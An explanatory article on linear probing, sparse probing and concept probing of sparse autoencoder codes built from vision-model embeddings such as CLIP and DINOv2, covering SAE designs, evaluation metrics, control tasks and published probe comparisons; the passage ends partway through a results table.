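# Linear probing and concept probing of sparse representations in vision models

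## Sparse representations, concepts and what a probe asks

Linear probing and concept probing are ways to find out which human concepts a neural network's representation of an image encodes. A vision model turns an image into an embedding, a dense vector of several hundred numbers or more, and the individual numbers rarely have an obvious meaning. Researchers can train a much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each embedding as a sparse code, a vector that often has thousands of entries, only a few of them non-zero. They hope that each entry, or latent, stands for something a person could name, such as a striped belly or an umbrella. Concept probing tests whether it does, using images that people have labelled.

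### Embeddings

Much of this work uses embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. Both are available as vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. An additional token, the class token, represents the whole image. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives 256 patch tokens and one class token. An embedding may therefore describe the whole image or a single patch, depending on which token the researchers use.

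Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, the training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. In the ViT-L/14 version, images and texts share a 768-dimensional space.

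Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without text or labels. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for patches that are masked in the student's input. The embeddings have 384 to 1,536 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

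Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what is in an image, so training on text may lose fine detail. If they are right, a property that captions seldom mention, such as the colour of a bird's legs, could be easier to find in DINOv2 than in CLIP. A test may then fail because of the embedding rather than the sparse code built on it.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest way to look for concepts in an embedding is to inspect one coordinate, or neuron, at a time. This tends to work poorly because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) shows a CLIP neuron whose most strongly activating images range from cellphones to rulers. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

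In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit, next to nine contrasting images, and asked which of two further images belonged with the first set. The unit was either a single neuron or a direction that can combine many neurons. Across 481 participants and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, people did better with directions than with single neurons, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique, rather than from an SAE, so the experiment is stronger evidence against single neurons than for SAEs.

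The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this effect in very small networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely present, it stored more of them, at oblique angles. This overlap causes interference. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. A network can filter out such weak signals by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero, and features that rarely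 occur together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence that real networks use superposition. They use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to explain how sparse coding can separate the concepts again.

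However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A research note on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives three other ways they can arise. The easiest to picture is a rotation. If two concepts lie along orthogonal directions in a plane, each at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the network has a separate dimension for each.

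### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE tries to recover the underlying directions without anyone naming them in advance. In the notation of *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on SAEs for frozen vision models (models whose weights no longer change), the input is an embedding $x$ of $d$ numbers and the SAE has $m$ latents. The encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent and passes the result through a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero:

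$$\pi = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e, \qquad z = \sigma(\pi).$$

The decoder rebuilds the embedding from the sparse code $z$:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d.$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned weight matrices, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the embedding space, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active. The dictionary size is $m$. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, use dictionary sizes 8 to 32 times the embedding dimension. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, go lower, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents, and allow 32 active latents per image in most of their SAEs.

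Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe the two aims as in tension: for a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser code normally means a worse reconstruction. Much of the work on SAE design looks for a better bargain between them. Five designs recur:

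- ReLU SAEs set negative pre-activations to zero and add an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, which pushes weak ones down to zero.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations for each embedding and need no sparsity penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n embeddings, so that one image can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set everything below it to zero, and penalise the number of active latents directly.
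- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, each of which must reconstruct the embedding by itself, and borrow their sparsity rule from one of the other designs.

Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 2.1, 1.5, 0.3 and −0.4. ReLU leaves three active, while TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 each leave two.

These details matter for concept probing because a latent counts as active whenever it is above zero, and some tests use only whether a latent is active. The 0.3 in the example might be a weak response to a related concept, yet in the ReLU code it counts as active just as a strong response would. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the JumpReLU threshold to remove such false positives without shrinking the strong activations. TopK normally gives a photograph of a bare wall as many active latents as one of a crowded street. When Bussmann, Leask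 and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the limit on embeddings from a language model, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per input.

The SAE's loss does not use labels, so an SAE can reconstruct embeddings accurately from a few latents and still divide up the visual world in ways that no person would. Klotz and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must measure how well latents match human concepts, and cannot infer this from the architecture or the reconstruction error.

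### Labelled images

Most of the labels come from three datasets. CUB-200-2011 contains bird photographs, 5,994 of them in the training set, annotated with 312 attributes for the colour, shape and pattern of parts such as the bill, breast and legs. The concepts are fine-grained, and each picture centres on a single bird.

COCO has everyday scenes with several objects in each, and labels for 80 object categories, such as umbrella, car and person. It has no attribute labels, so Klotz and colleagues treat the object categories as concepts.

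ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that arranges sets of synonyms in a hierarchy from specific to general. Olson and colleagues give the example of the class Pembroke Corgi, which sits under corgi, which sits under dog. Researchers can use the hierarchy to test for concepts broader than the classes. For example, a latent that is active for every breed of dog matches the concept dog very well, even though it matches the class Pembroke Corgi poorly.

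### Precision, recall and F1

To score a latent or a classifier against yes-or-no labels, researchers count true positives (TP, the concept is present and the answer is yes), false positives (FP, absent but yes) and false negatives (FN, present but no). Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of images with the concept that get a "yes". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are reasonably high:

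$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is more familiar, but it is misleading when a concept is rare. For example, we can compare three ways of answering on a set of 10,000 photographs, of which 200 (2%) contain an umbrella.

| Rule | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no" | 98% | 0 by convention | 0 | 0 |
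| Always answer "yes" | 2% | 2% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Answer "yes" when a certain latent is active (300 images, 150 with umbrellas) | 98% | 50% | 75% | 0.60 |

The latent detects three quarters of the umbrellas, but its accuracy is exactly the same as that of a rule that always answers "no". That rule gives no positive answers, so its precision is zero divided by zero, which Klotz and colleagues turn into zero by adding a tiny constant to the denominators. Rare concepts are normal in these datasets. Klotz and colleagues count an average of 32 of the 312 attributes per CUB image, so answering "no" to everything would be about 90% accurate.

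F1 has its own weakness because it depends on how common the concept is. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.04 for the umbrellas but 0.67 for a concept that appears in half of the images. An F1 of 0.6 can therefore be impressive for a rare concept but worse than always answering "yes" for a common one. To judge the score, a reader needs the frequency of the concept and preferably a random baseline, which is the score that the same measure gives to an untrained, partly frozen or random code.

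### Three different questions

Researchers use the word "probing" in several senses. Olson and colleagues apply it to a range of tests, from classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of image to steering an image generator's output. Pach and colleagues describe SAEs as a way of probing a model. Klotz and colleagues test concepts mainly by matching each label to the latent or set of latents whose activity agrees with it best. They train linear classifiers on the embeddings only to get an upper bound. Here, concept probing means any test that uses labelled examples to find whether and where a representation encodes a named concept. Many papers call latents "features", and some call them "neurons".

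The broadest question is whether a classifier can read the concept from the code at all. Linear probes test this by training a linear classifier on the frozen code, and the classifier may use every latent. A stricter test is whether a few latents carry the concept. Sparse probes, which may use only k latents, test for this, and so does matching. Polysemanticity scores start from a latent instead of a concept, and assess whether it responds to only one thing. They measure how similar the images that activate it are, without identifying what those images have in common.

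A code can do well on one of these and badly on another. Klotz and colleagues imagine an SAE that splits "striped belly" between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Each latent responds to one thing, and a probe could recover the concept from the pair, but neither latent alone agrees well with the label. Pach and colleagues show an SAE latent for parrots. COCO has a label for birds but none for parrots, so such a latent would have high precision and poor recall for "bird", even if it detected parrots perfectly. A dataset can also make a latent look more selective than it is. A latent that responded to both cellphones and rulers would appear to respond only to cellphones on any set of photographs without rulers.

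## What a linear probe over the whole code measures

A linear probe can use every number in a representation. Researchers can therefore train the same kind of probe on an embedding and on the sparse code an SAE makes from it, to see whether the SAE has made a concept easier or harder to read.

### How a linear probe works

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each latent in the code $z$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability:

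$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}.$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the probe gives a low probability to the right answer. Most researchers also regularise the probe, usually by adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. The vision model and the SAE stay frozen, so training cannot reshape the code to suit the concept. Researchers score the probe on images held out from training. With many classes, the probe has one set of weights per class.

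Linear probing in computer vision goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Alain and Bengio trained a probe on each of a series of layers in ResNet50. The probes' error on ImageNet fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block.

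In one protocol from *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a linear probe takes the average of an image's 256 patch tokens as input and trains on 50 images from each ImageNet class. The protocol uses a tenth of these images to choose among three regularisation strengths, then retrains the probe on all 50,000 and measures its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set.

### Information that is present and information that a probe can use

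Alain and Bengio's result looks paradoxical, because a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. This is the data processing inequality. For a concept $c$, an embedding $x$ and a code $z$ computed from $x$ alone, it says that

$$I(c; z) \le I(c; x),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Alain and Bengio illustrate the puzzle with two versions of a photograph of a lion, one as an image and one as a page of hexadecimal code. The page of code contains more information, but only the image would warn a person in time.

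Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave this distinction a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, and measure how much the input improves the best prediction that the family can make:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(x \to c) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(c) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(c \mid x).$$

The first term is the lowest average cross-entropy that a predictor in the family can reach without seeing the input, and the second is the lowest it can reach when it sees the input. If the family includes every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear probes, the result is the information that a linear probe can use. Processing the input can increase this quantity, but not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information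 as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it.

The measure also works for rare concepts, where accuracy can be misleading. If 2% of photographs contain an umbrella, always answering "no umbrella" is 98% accurate but provides no usable information. The best constant prediction, a 2% probability of an umbrella, has a cross-entropy of 0.14 bits per photograph. A probe that lowers this to 0.06 bits provides 0.08 bits of usable information.

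Like a deeper layer, an SAE cannot add information about a particular image, because it computes the code from the embedding alone, but it can make a concept easier for a linear probe to detect. Suppose that one direction in the embedding runs from −1 for black birds, through 0 for grey ones, to +1 for white ones. A linear probe on this coordinate can make only one cut, so it cannot separate grey birds from both black and white ones. If an SAE has one latent for black and another for white, and grey birds activate neither, a linear probe can separate them by putting a threshold on the sum of the two latents.

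| Bird | Embedding coordinate | "White" latent | "Black" latent | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A linear probe on the code can classify a bird as grey whenever the sum of the "white" and "black" latents is below 0.5. The code contains no new information, since the coordinate is the "white" latent minus the "black" one. But the SAE can destroy information. With JumpReLU thresholds of 0.5, a light grey bird at 0.3 and a mid-grey one at 0 would get the same code, so no classifier could tell them apart from the code alone.

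Extra width alone does not produce such gains. Before the function $\sigma$ sets entries to zero, every pre-activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding plus a constant. A weighted sum of pre-activations therefore has the same form, and a linear probe could have found it in the embedding. Any new usable information has to come from $\sigma$, which can also lose information. Olson and colleagues found evidence that $\sigma$ can remove information about the classes that the encoder had kept. Probes on codes from SAEs with strong sparsity penalties could be much less accurate, particularly for CLIP, but probes on the pre-activations reached high accuracy again.

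### Control tasks and selectivity

A high score may come as much from the probe's training as from the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check for this and tests it on ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

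| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task but differ widely in how much they can memorise. This is a good argument for linear probes, although even the ordinary linear probe got 71% of the arbitrary labels right. Limiting the size of the probe reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. A suitable penalty on the weights also reduced it, but dropout, the most popular form of regularisation at the time, did not reliably do so.

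Selectivity can also distinguish between representations that give similar probe accuracy. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with an untrained layer in its place, but the selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on recognising individual words.

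To apply the idea to images, a researcher has to choose what replaces the word. In CUB the natural choice is the species. Most cardinals are red, so a probe for "red breast" can do well by recognising cardinals, without using the colour of the breast in the picture. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a paper on language models, uses two controls that would fit this case. Its groups are positions in a chain of reasoning, and in CUB they would be species. One control gives every member of a group the same random label, which would measure how well the probe can memorise an arbitrary list of species. The other shuffles the real labels within each group, which would keep the share of red breasts in each species but break the link to individual photographs. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using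 information about the particular bird.

A simpler control estimates chance performance by shuffling all the labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses this control and averages the score over ten shuffles. It is a weak test of memorisation because randomly shuffled labels leave no pattern that could carry over to held-out images. Species do carry over, since the same ones appear in the training and held-out sets.

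These checks matter more for sparse codes because the codes are wide. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs can fit random labels, which would make its measurements meaningless. An SAE with 8-fold expansion turns a CLIP embedding of 768 numbers into a code of 6,144 latents, and CUB has only 5,994 training images. If the codes of those images are linearly independent, a probe without regularisation can fit any set of labels perfectly. Held-out images would expose this overfitting, but not a probe that memorises species. An SAE could make memorising species easier. If it had one latent for each species, the probe could solve the species control by giving each latent the weight its random label required.

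In that case, though, the high control score would come from the code rather than from an overly powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection to control tasks in general. A representation can help a probe learn even random labels if it makes the identity of each word, or each species, very easy to read. Low selectivity therefore shows only that the probe could have taken a shortcut.

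### Random features

Even a selective probe may be picking up something that neither the vision model nor the SAE learned. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small network for handwritten digits before the network was trained, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studied this effect in a simulation that passed two known numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly, and a trained network of the same width did no better. The paper also tested the reverse direction, predicting the network's features linearly from the two numbers. At large widths, the numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's features, compared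 with 99% in a network trained with strong regularisation.

Kutluozen and colleagues also applied their tests to six pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP. The models had more structure than a random network, but the factors that a probe could read were far from dominating the representation. These tests used dense embeddings, but the same warning applies to SAEs, because an untrained SAE is a wide random transformation followed by a non-linear function, which can make a concept linearly readable without having learned it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that language-model SAEs with frozen random parts did nearly as well as fully trained ones, even on sparse probes. A probe's accuracy on a trained SAE should therefore be compared with probe accuracy on the original embedding and on an untrained SAE of the same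 size.

### ImageNet accuracy before and after the SAE

Olson and colleagues made the first of these comparisons on a large scale. They took final-layer class-token embeddings from DINOv2 and CLIP, and the corresponding embeddings from a ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of the ImageNet training images, then trained one linear classifier on the embeddings and another on the SAE codes, with identical settings. The SAEs in the table below had 8-fold expansion and a sparsity weight $\lambda$ of 0.5.

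The classifiers were tested on the ordinary validation images and on four sets that differ from the training data. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs with a similar mix of classes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs selected because they are hard for classifiers, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic depictions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

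| Input to the classifier | Validation | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 embedding | 83.23 | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 |
| DINOv2 sparse code | 83.84 | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 |
| CLIP embedding | 79.67 | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 |
| CLIP sparse code | 81.85 | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 |
| ResNet embedding | 80.14 | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 |
| ResNet sparse code | 78.28 | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 |

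The table only partly supports Olson and colleagues' conclusion that SAEs do better than the original embeddings on unfamiliar kinds of image. The DINOv2 code scores 3.6 points higher than the embedding on ImageNet-A and slightly higher on three other sets, but 8.8 points lower on ImageNet-R. The CLIP code does better than the embedding on three sets and worse on two, and the ResNet code does worse on all five. On average over the four unfamiliar sets, the sparse code scores lower than the embedding for all three models, by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for the ResNet.

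The code cannot contain more information than the embedding, so the gains on the validation set need an explanation. Olson and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may have made the ImageNet classes easier to fit because they were first trained on ImageNet images. This would fit the results in the table, where art, the set that looks least like ImageNet photographs, is the only unfamiliar set on which every model does worse with the code than with the embedding. They also point out that more tuning, which they lacked the resources to do, might have improved the classifiers on the raw embeddings. Using identical settings does not solve this problem, because embeddings and codes can differ in scale, and a learning rate that suits one may be poor for the other.

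With $\lambda$ set to zero, so that nothing pushed the code to be sparse, accuracy was similar to that of the raw embedding. The greater width and the ReLU were therefore not enough by themselves, and the gain seems to depend on sparsity. It is unclear whether sparsity helped by making the latents correspond more closely to the classes or by making the classifier easier to train.

### A comparison where the embedding wins

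Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, got a less favourable result for sparse codes. They used mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and embeddings from DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, which connects an image encoder to a language model. They used TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with two, four or eight times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. Before training each logistic regression, they rescaled every input to the same mean and spread, which removes the difference in scale between embeddings and codes.

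| Model | Accuracy on embeddings | Codes with 10 active latents | Codes with 64 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.08% | 89.80–90.90% | 91.77–92.36% |
| CLIP | 89.83% | 56.45–72.06% | 86.84–88.24% |
| BLIP2 | 96.49% | 89.42–91.07% | 94.82–95.47% |

Each range covers six SAEs. None matches the embedding, but with 64 active latents they fall short by at most three points. With 10 active latents, the gap is two to seven points for DINOv3 and BLIP2 but 18 to 33 points for CLIP.

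Reconstruction quality does not explain why probe accuracy drops so much more for CLIP. With 10 active latents, the SAEs reproduced 67–72% of the variance of DINOv3's embeddings and 67–71% of CLIP's. The share was slightly lower for BLIP2, at 62–67%, yet the probes on its codes were about 90% accurate. Two SAEs can lose the same share of the variance while one loses far more of the information useful for classification.

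Several differences between the studies may explain why Filus and Pokuciński found only losses where Olson and colleagues found some gains. Filus and Pokuciński's SAEs had a hard limit on the number of active latents, while those in Olson and colleagues' table had a fairly mild sparsity penalty. The rescaling may also have removed an advantage that the codes had in the other study. Filus and Pokuciński trained their probes with one fixed regularisation strength and for at most 25 iterations, which may have lowered accuracy on the widest codes. In both studies, a code with enough active latents keeps most of the class information that a linear probe can use. Neither comparison includes an untrained SAE, so they do not show how much of the probes' accuracy depends on the directions that the SAEs learned.

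### Why an accurate probe says little about single latents

A probe over the whole code can add up very weak evidence from many latents, so it does not test whether any single latent stands for the concept.

Suppose that a concept is present in half of the images, and that a code has 100 latents, each with a Gaussian distribution. In images with the concept, the average of every latent is higher by 0.3 standard deviations. Within each group of images, the latents vary independently. (Real latents are never negative and usually zero, but Gaussian ones make the arithmetic simple.) The best rule for a single latent is to cut halfway between the two averages, 0.15 standard deviations from each. It gives the right answer with probability

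$$\Phi(0.15) \approx 0.56,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is hardly better than tossing a coin, and no latent does better than any other.

Suppose the probe adds up all 100 latents. The two groups' average sums then differ by 100 × 0.3 = 30. Because the latents are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √100 = 10. The averages are therefore three standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them is right with probability $\Phi(1.5) \approx 0.93$. In general, $n$ such latents give an accuracy of $\Phi(0.15\sqrt{n})$.

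| Latents used | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 63% | 77% | 93% | 99.9% |

The full probe could also score 93% on a very different code, in which one latent separates the groups by three standard deviations and the other 99 have nothing to do with the concept. Only this second code has a "striped belly" latent, so the score doesn't show whether a code has one.

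The example assumes that the latents are independent within each group. If every pair instead had a correlation of 0.1, the accuracy of all 100 together would drop from 93% to about 68%, because much of the noise would no longer cancel out. Real latents often occur together, so adding more of them is likely to help less than in the table. However, real codes also have thousands of latents that a probe can use.

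The probe's weights also do not show how many latents are needed to predict the concept. If two latents always have the same activation, weights of 2 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 1 and 1. The squared weights sum to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so a probe that penalises the sum of squared weights splits the weight between the two latents. A large weight can also mean only that a latent has small activations. Researchers need sparse probes to test whether a few latents are enough.

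Experiments on real models show that a single direction can be a poor classifier. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings of images and captions from CLIP and three similar models. They then used each latent's direction by itself to classify embeddings as image or text. This should be easy, because the two kinds of embedding lie in separate regions of the space. Some directions were almost perfect classifiers, but a substantial number were close to chance.

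Klotz and colleagues found a similar gap for the bird attributes in CUB. In all of their SAEs, the best-matching latent, or set of up to three latents, had a much lower F1 than linear probes on the raw embeddings, which they used as an upper bound. They take this to mean that the SAEs recover only part of the attribute information as individual latents. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, since the probes could use every value in the embedding, while the matching used only whether a latent was active.

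## Sparse probing of a few latents

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights, where k is often one or five. It tests whether a few latents are enough to predict a concept, whereas a probe over the whole code can succeed by adding up weak evidence from hundreds of latents. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) proposed the method for locating concepts in the individual neurons of language models. Researchers now use it on SAE latents in language and vision models.

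### How a k-sparse probe works

The difficulty is choosing which latents to keep. A code of 6,144 latents has about 7 × 10¹⁶ subsets of five, far too many to test, so researchers usually rank the latents one at a time:

1. Divide the labelled images into a training set and a test set.
2. Score each latent by how well its activity separates the training images that show the concept from those that do not.
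3. Keep the k latents with the highest scores.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these latents on the training images.
5. Measure how well it predicts the labels of the test images.

The latents must be ranked without using the test images. Among thousands of latents, a few will separate any small set of images by chance, so ranking and testing on the same images would overstate the probe's accuracy.

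The simplest ranking rule is the mean difference, the gap between a latent's average activation on images with the concept and on images without it:

$$s_i = \left|\bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-}\right|.$$

Another rule scores each latent by its mutual information with the label. A third trains a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and ranks the latents by the size of their weights.

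These rules can give different results. Suppose a code has the umbrella latent from the earlier example and a latent for outdoor scenes. The outdoor latent is active only slightly more often in umbrella photographs than in others, but its activations are ten times as large as the umbrella latent's.

| | Umbrella latent | Outdoor latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active on photographs with umbrellas | 75% | 40% |
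| Active on photographs without umbrellas | 1.5% | 30% |
| Activation when active | 1 | 10 |
| Mean difference | 0.73 | 1.0 |
| Mean difference after rescaling | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information (active or not) | 0.066 bits | 0.0006 bits |

Ranking by mean difference puts the outdoor latent first, although it carries almost no information about umbrellas. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing each latent's activations by their average size when the latent is active.

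Both the mean difference and mutual information score each latent separately, so the top five may all detect the same umbrellas and miss the same ones. An L1 probe fits all the latents together and tends to drop duplicates. But the result depends on scale, because a latent with large activations needs only a small weight. Gurnee and colleagues added two slower methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats until only k remain. Optimal sparse probing finds the provably best subset but is practical only for small k.

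Pooling also matters when the model produces a code for every patch or word but the label applies to the whole image or text. If an umbrella fills 4 of 256 patches and its latent has an activation of 1 on those patches and 0 elsewhere, the maximum over the image is 1 but the average is 0.016. Pooling can also make different latents indistinguishable. Gurnee and colleagues point out that after averaging over a French sentence, a neuron for French nouns looks the same as one for French verbs. In an image, a latent for umbrella handles could look the same as one for umbrella canopies.

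### How the score changes with k

A curve of accuracy against k shows how concentrated the concept is. For the earlier code with 100 weak latents, the curve starts near chance and climbs slowly. For the code with one strong latent, it is flat at 93% from the start.

In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with a design whose decoder also uses products of latents, measuring how much F1 rose when probes used five latents instead of one. On six text-classification tasks with GPT-2 Small, a TopK SAE had an average F1 of 67.1% with one latent and gained 15.2 points with five. The new design started at 77.9% and gained 6.8 points. Koromilas and colleagues interpret the smaller gain as a sign that each concept depends on fewer latents. The starting level matters as much as the gain, because the gain is also small when none of the latents is related to the concept.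 The difference between the designs shrank from 10.8 points with one latent to 2.4 with five, so testing only at k = 5 would have missed most of it.

At larger k, two SAEs with very different latents can get the same score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained language-model SAEs after removing the single direction that accounted for most of the variance. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Yet the average accuracy of 20-latent probes across four tasks changed by less than one point in every model.

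### Neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 concepts in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupations of famous people. The probes used ordinary neurons rather than SAE latents.

In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broad properties of the context, such as whether the text was Python code. In the early layers, the models represented compound words such as "social security" with combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. A few of these neurons together could identify a phrase that none of them identified alone, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, but the trend varied across concepts. As models grew, some concepts gained a dedicated neuron,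 others split into more specific concepts, and many did not change.

If an SAE undoes superposition, a concept that needs several neurons should need only one latent. Sparse probes on SAE codes test this.

### SAE probes on 113 language tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on a language model's raw activations, which are the equivalent of a vision model's embeddings. They expected SAE latents to help when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a probe that chooses among meaningful latents should be less likely to overfit than one that can use any direction.

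They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each text. The SAE probes ranked latents by mean difference, kept 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. On the raw activations, Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier:

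- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the principal components, the directions of greatest variance
- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network

They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. To find out what SAEs add, they chose the best raw-activation classifier for each task on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. Choosing on validation data prevents an SAE probe from winning merely because it happened to do best on the test data out of many tried. When the validation data were unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

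| Setting | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
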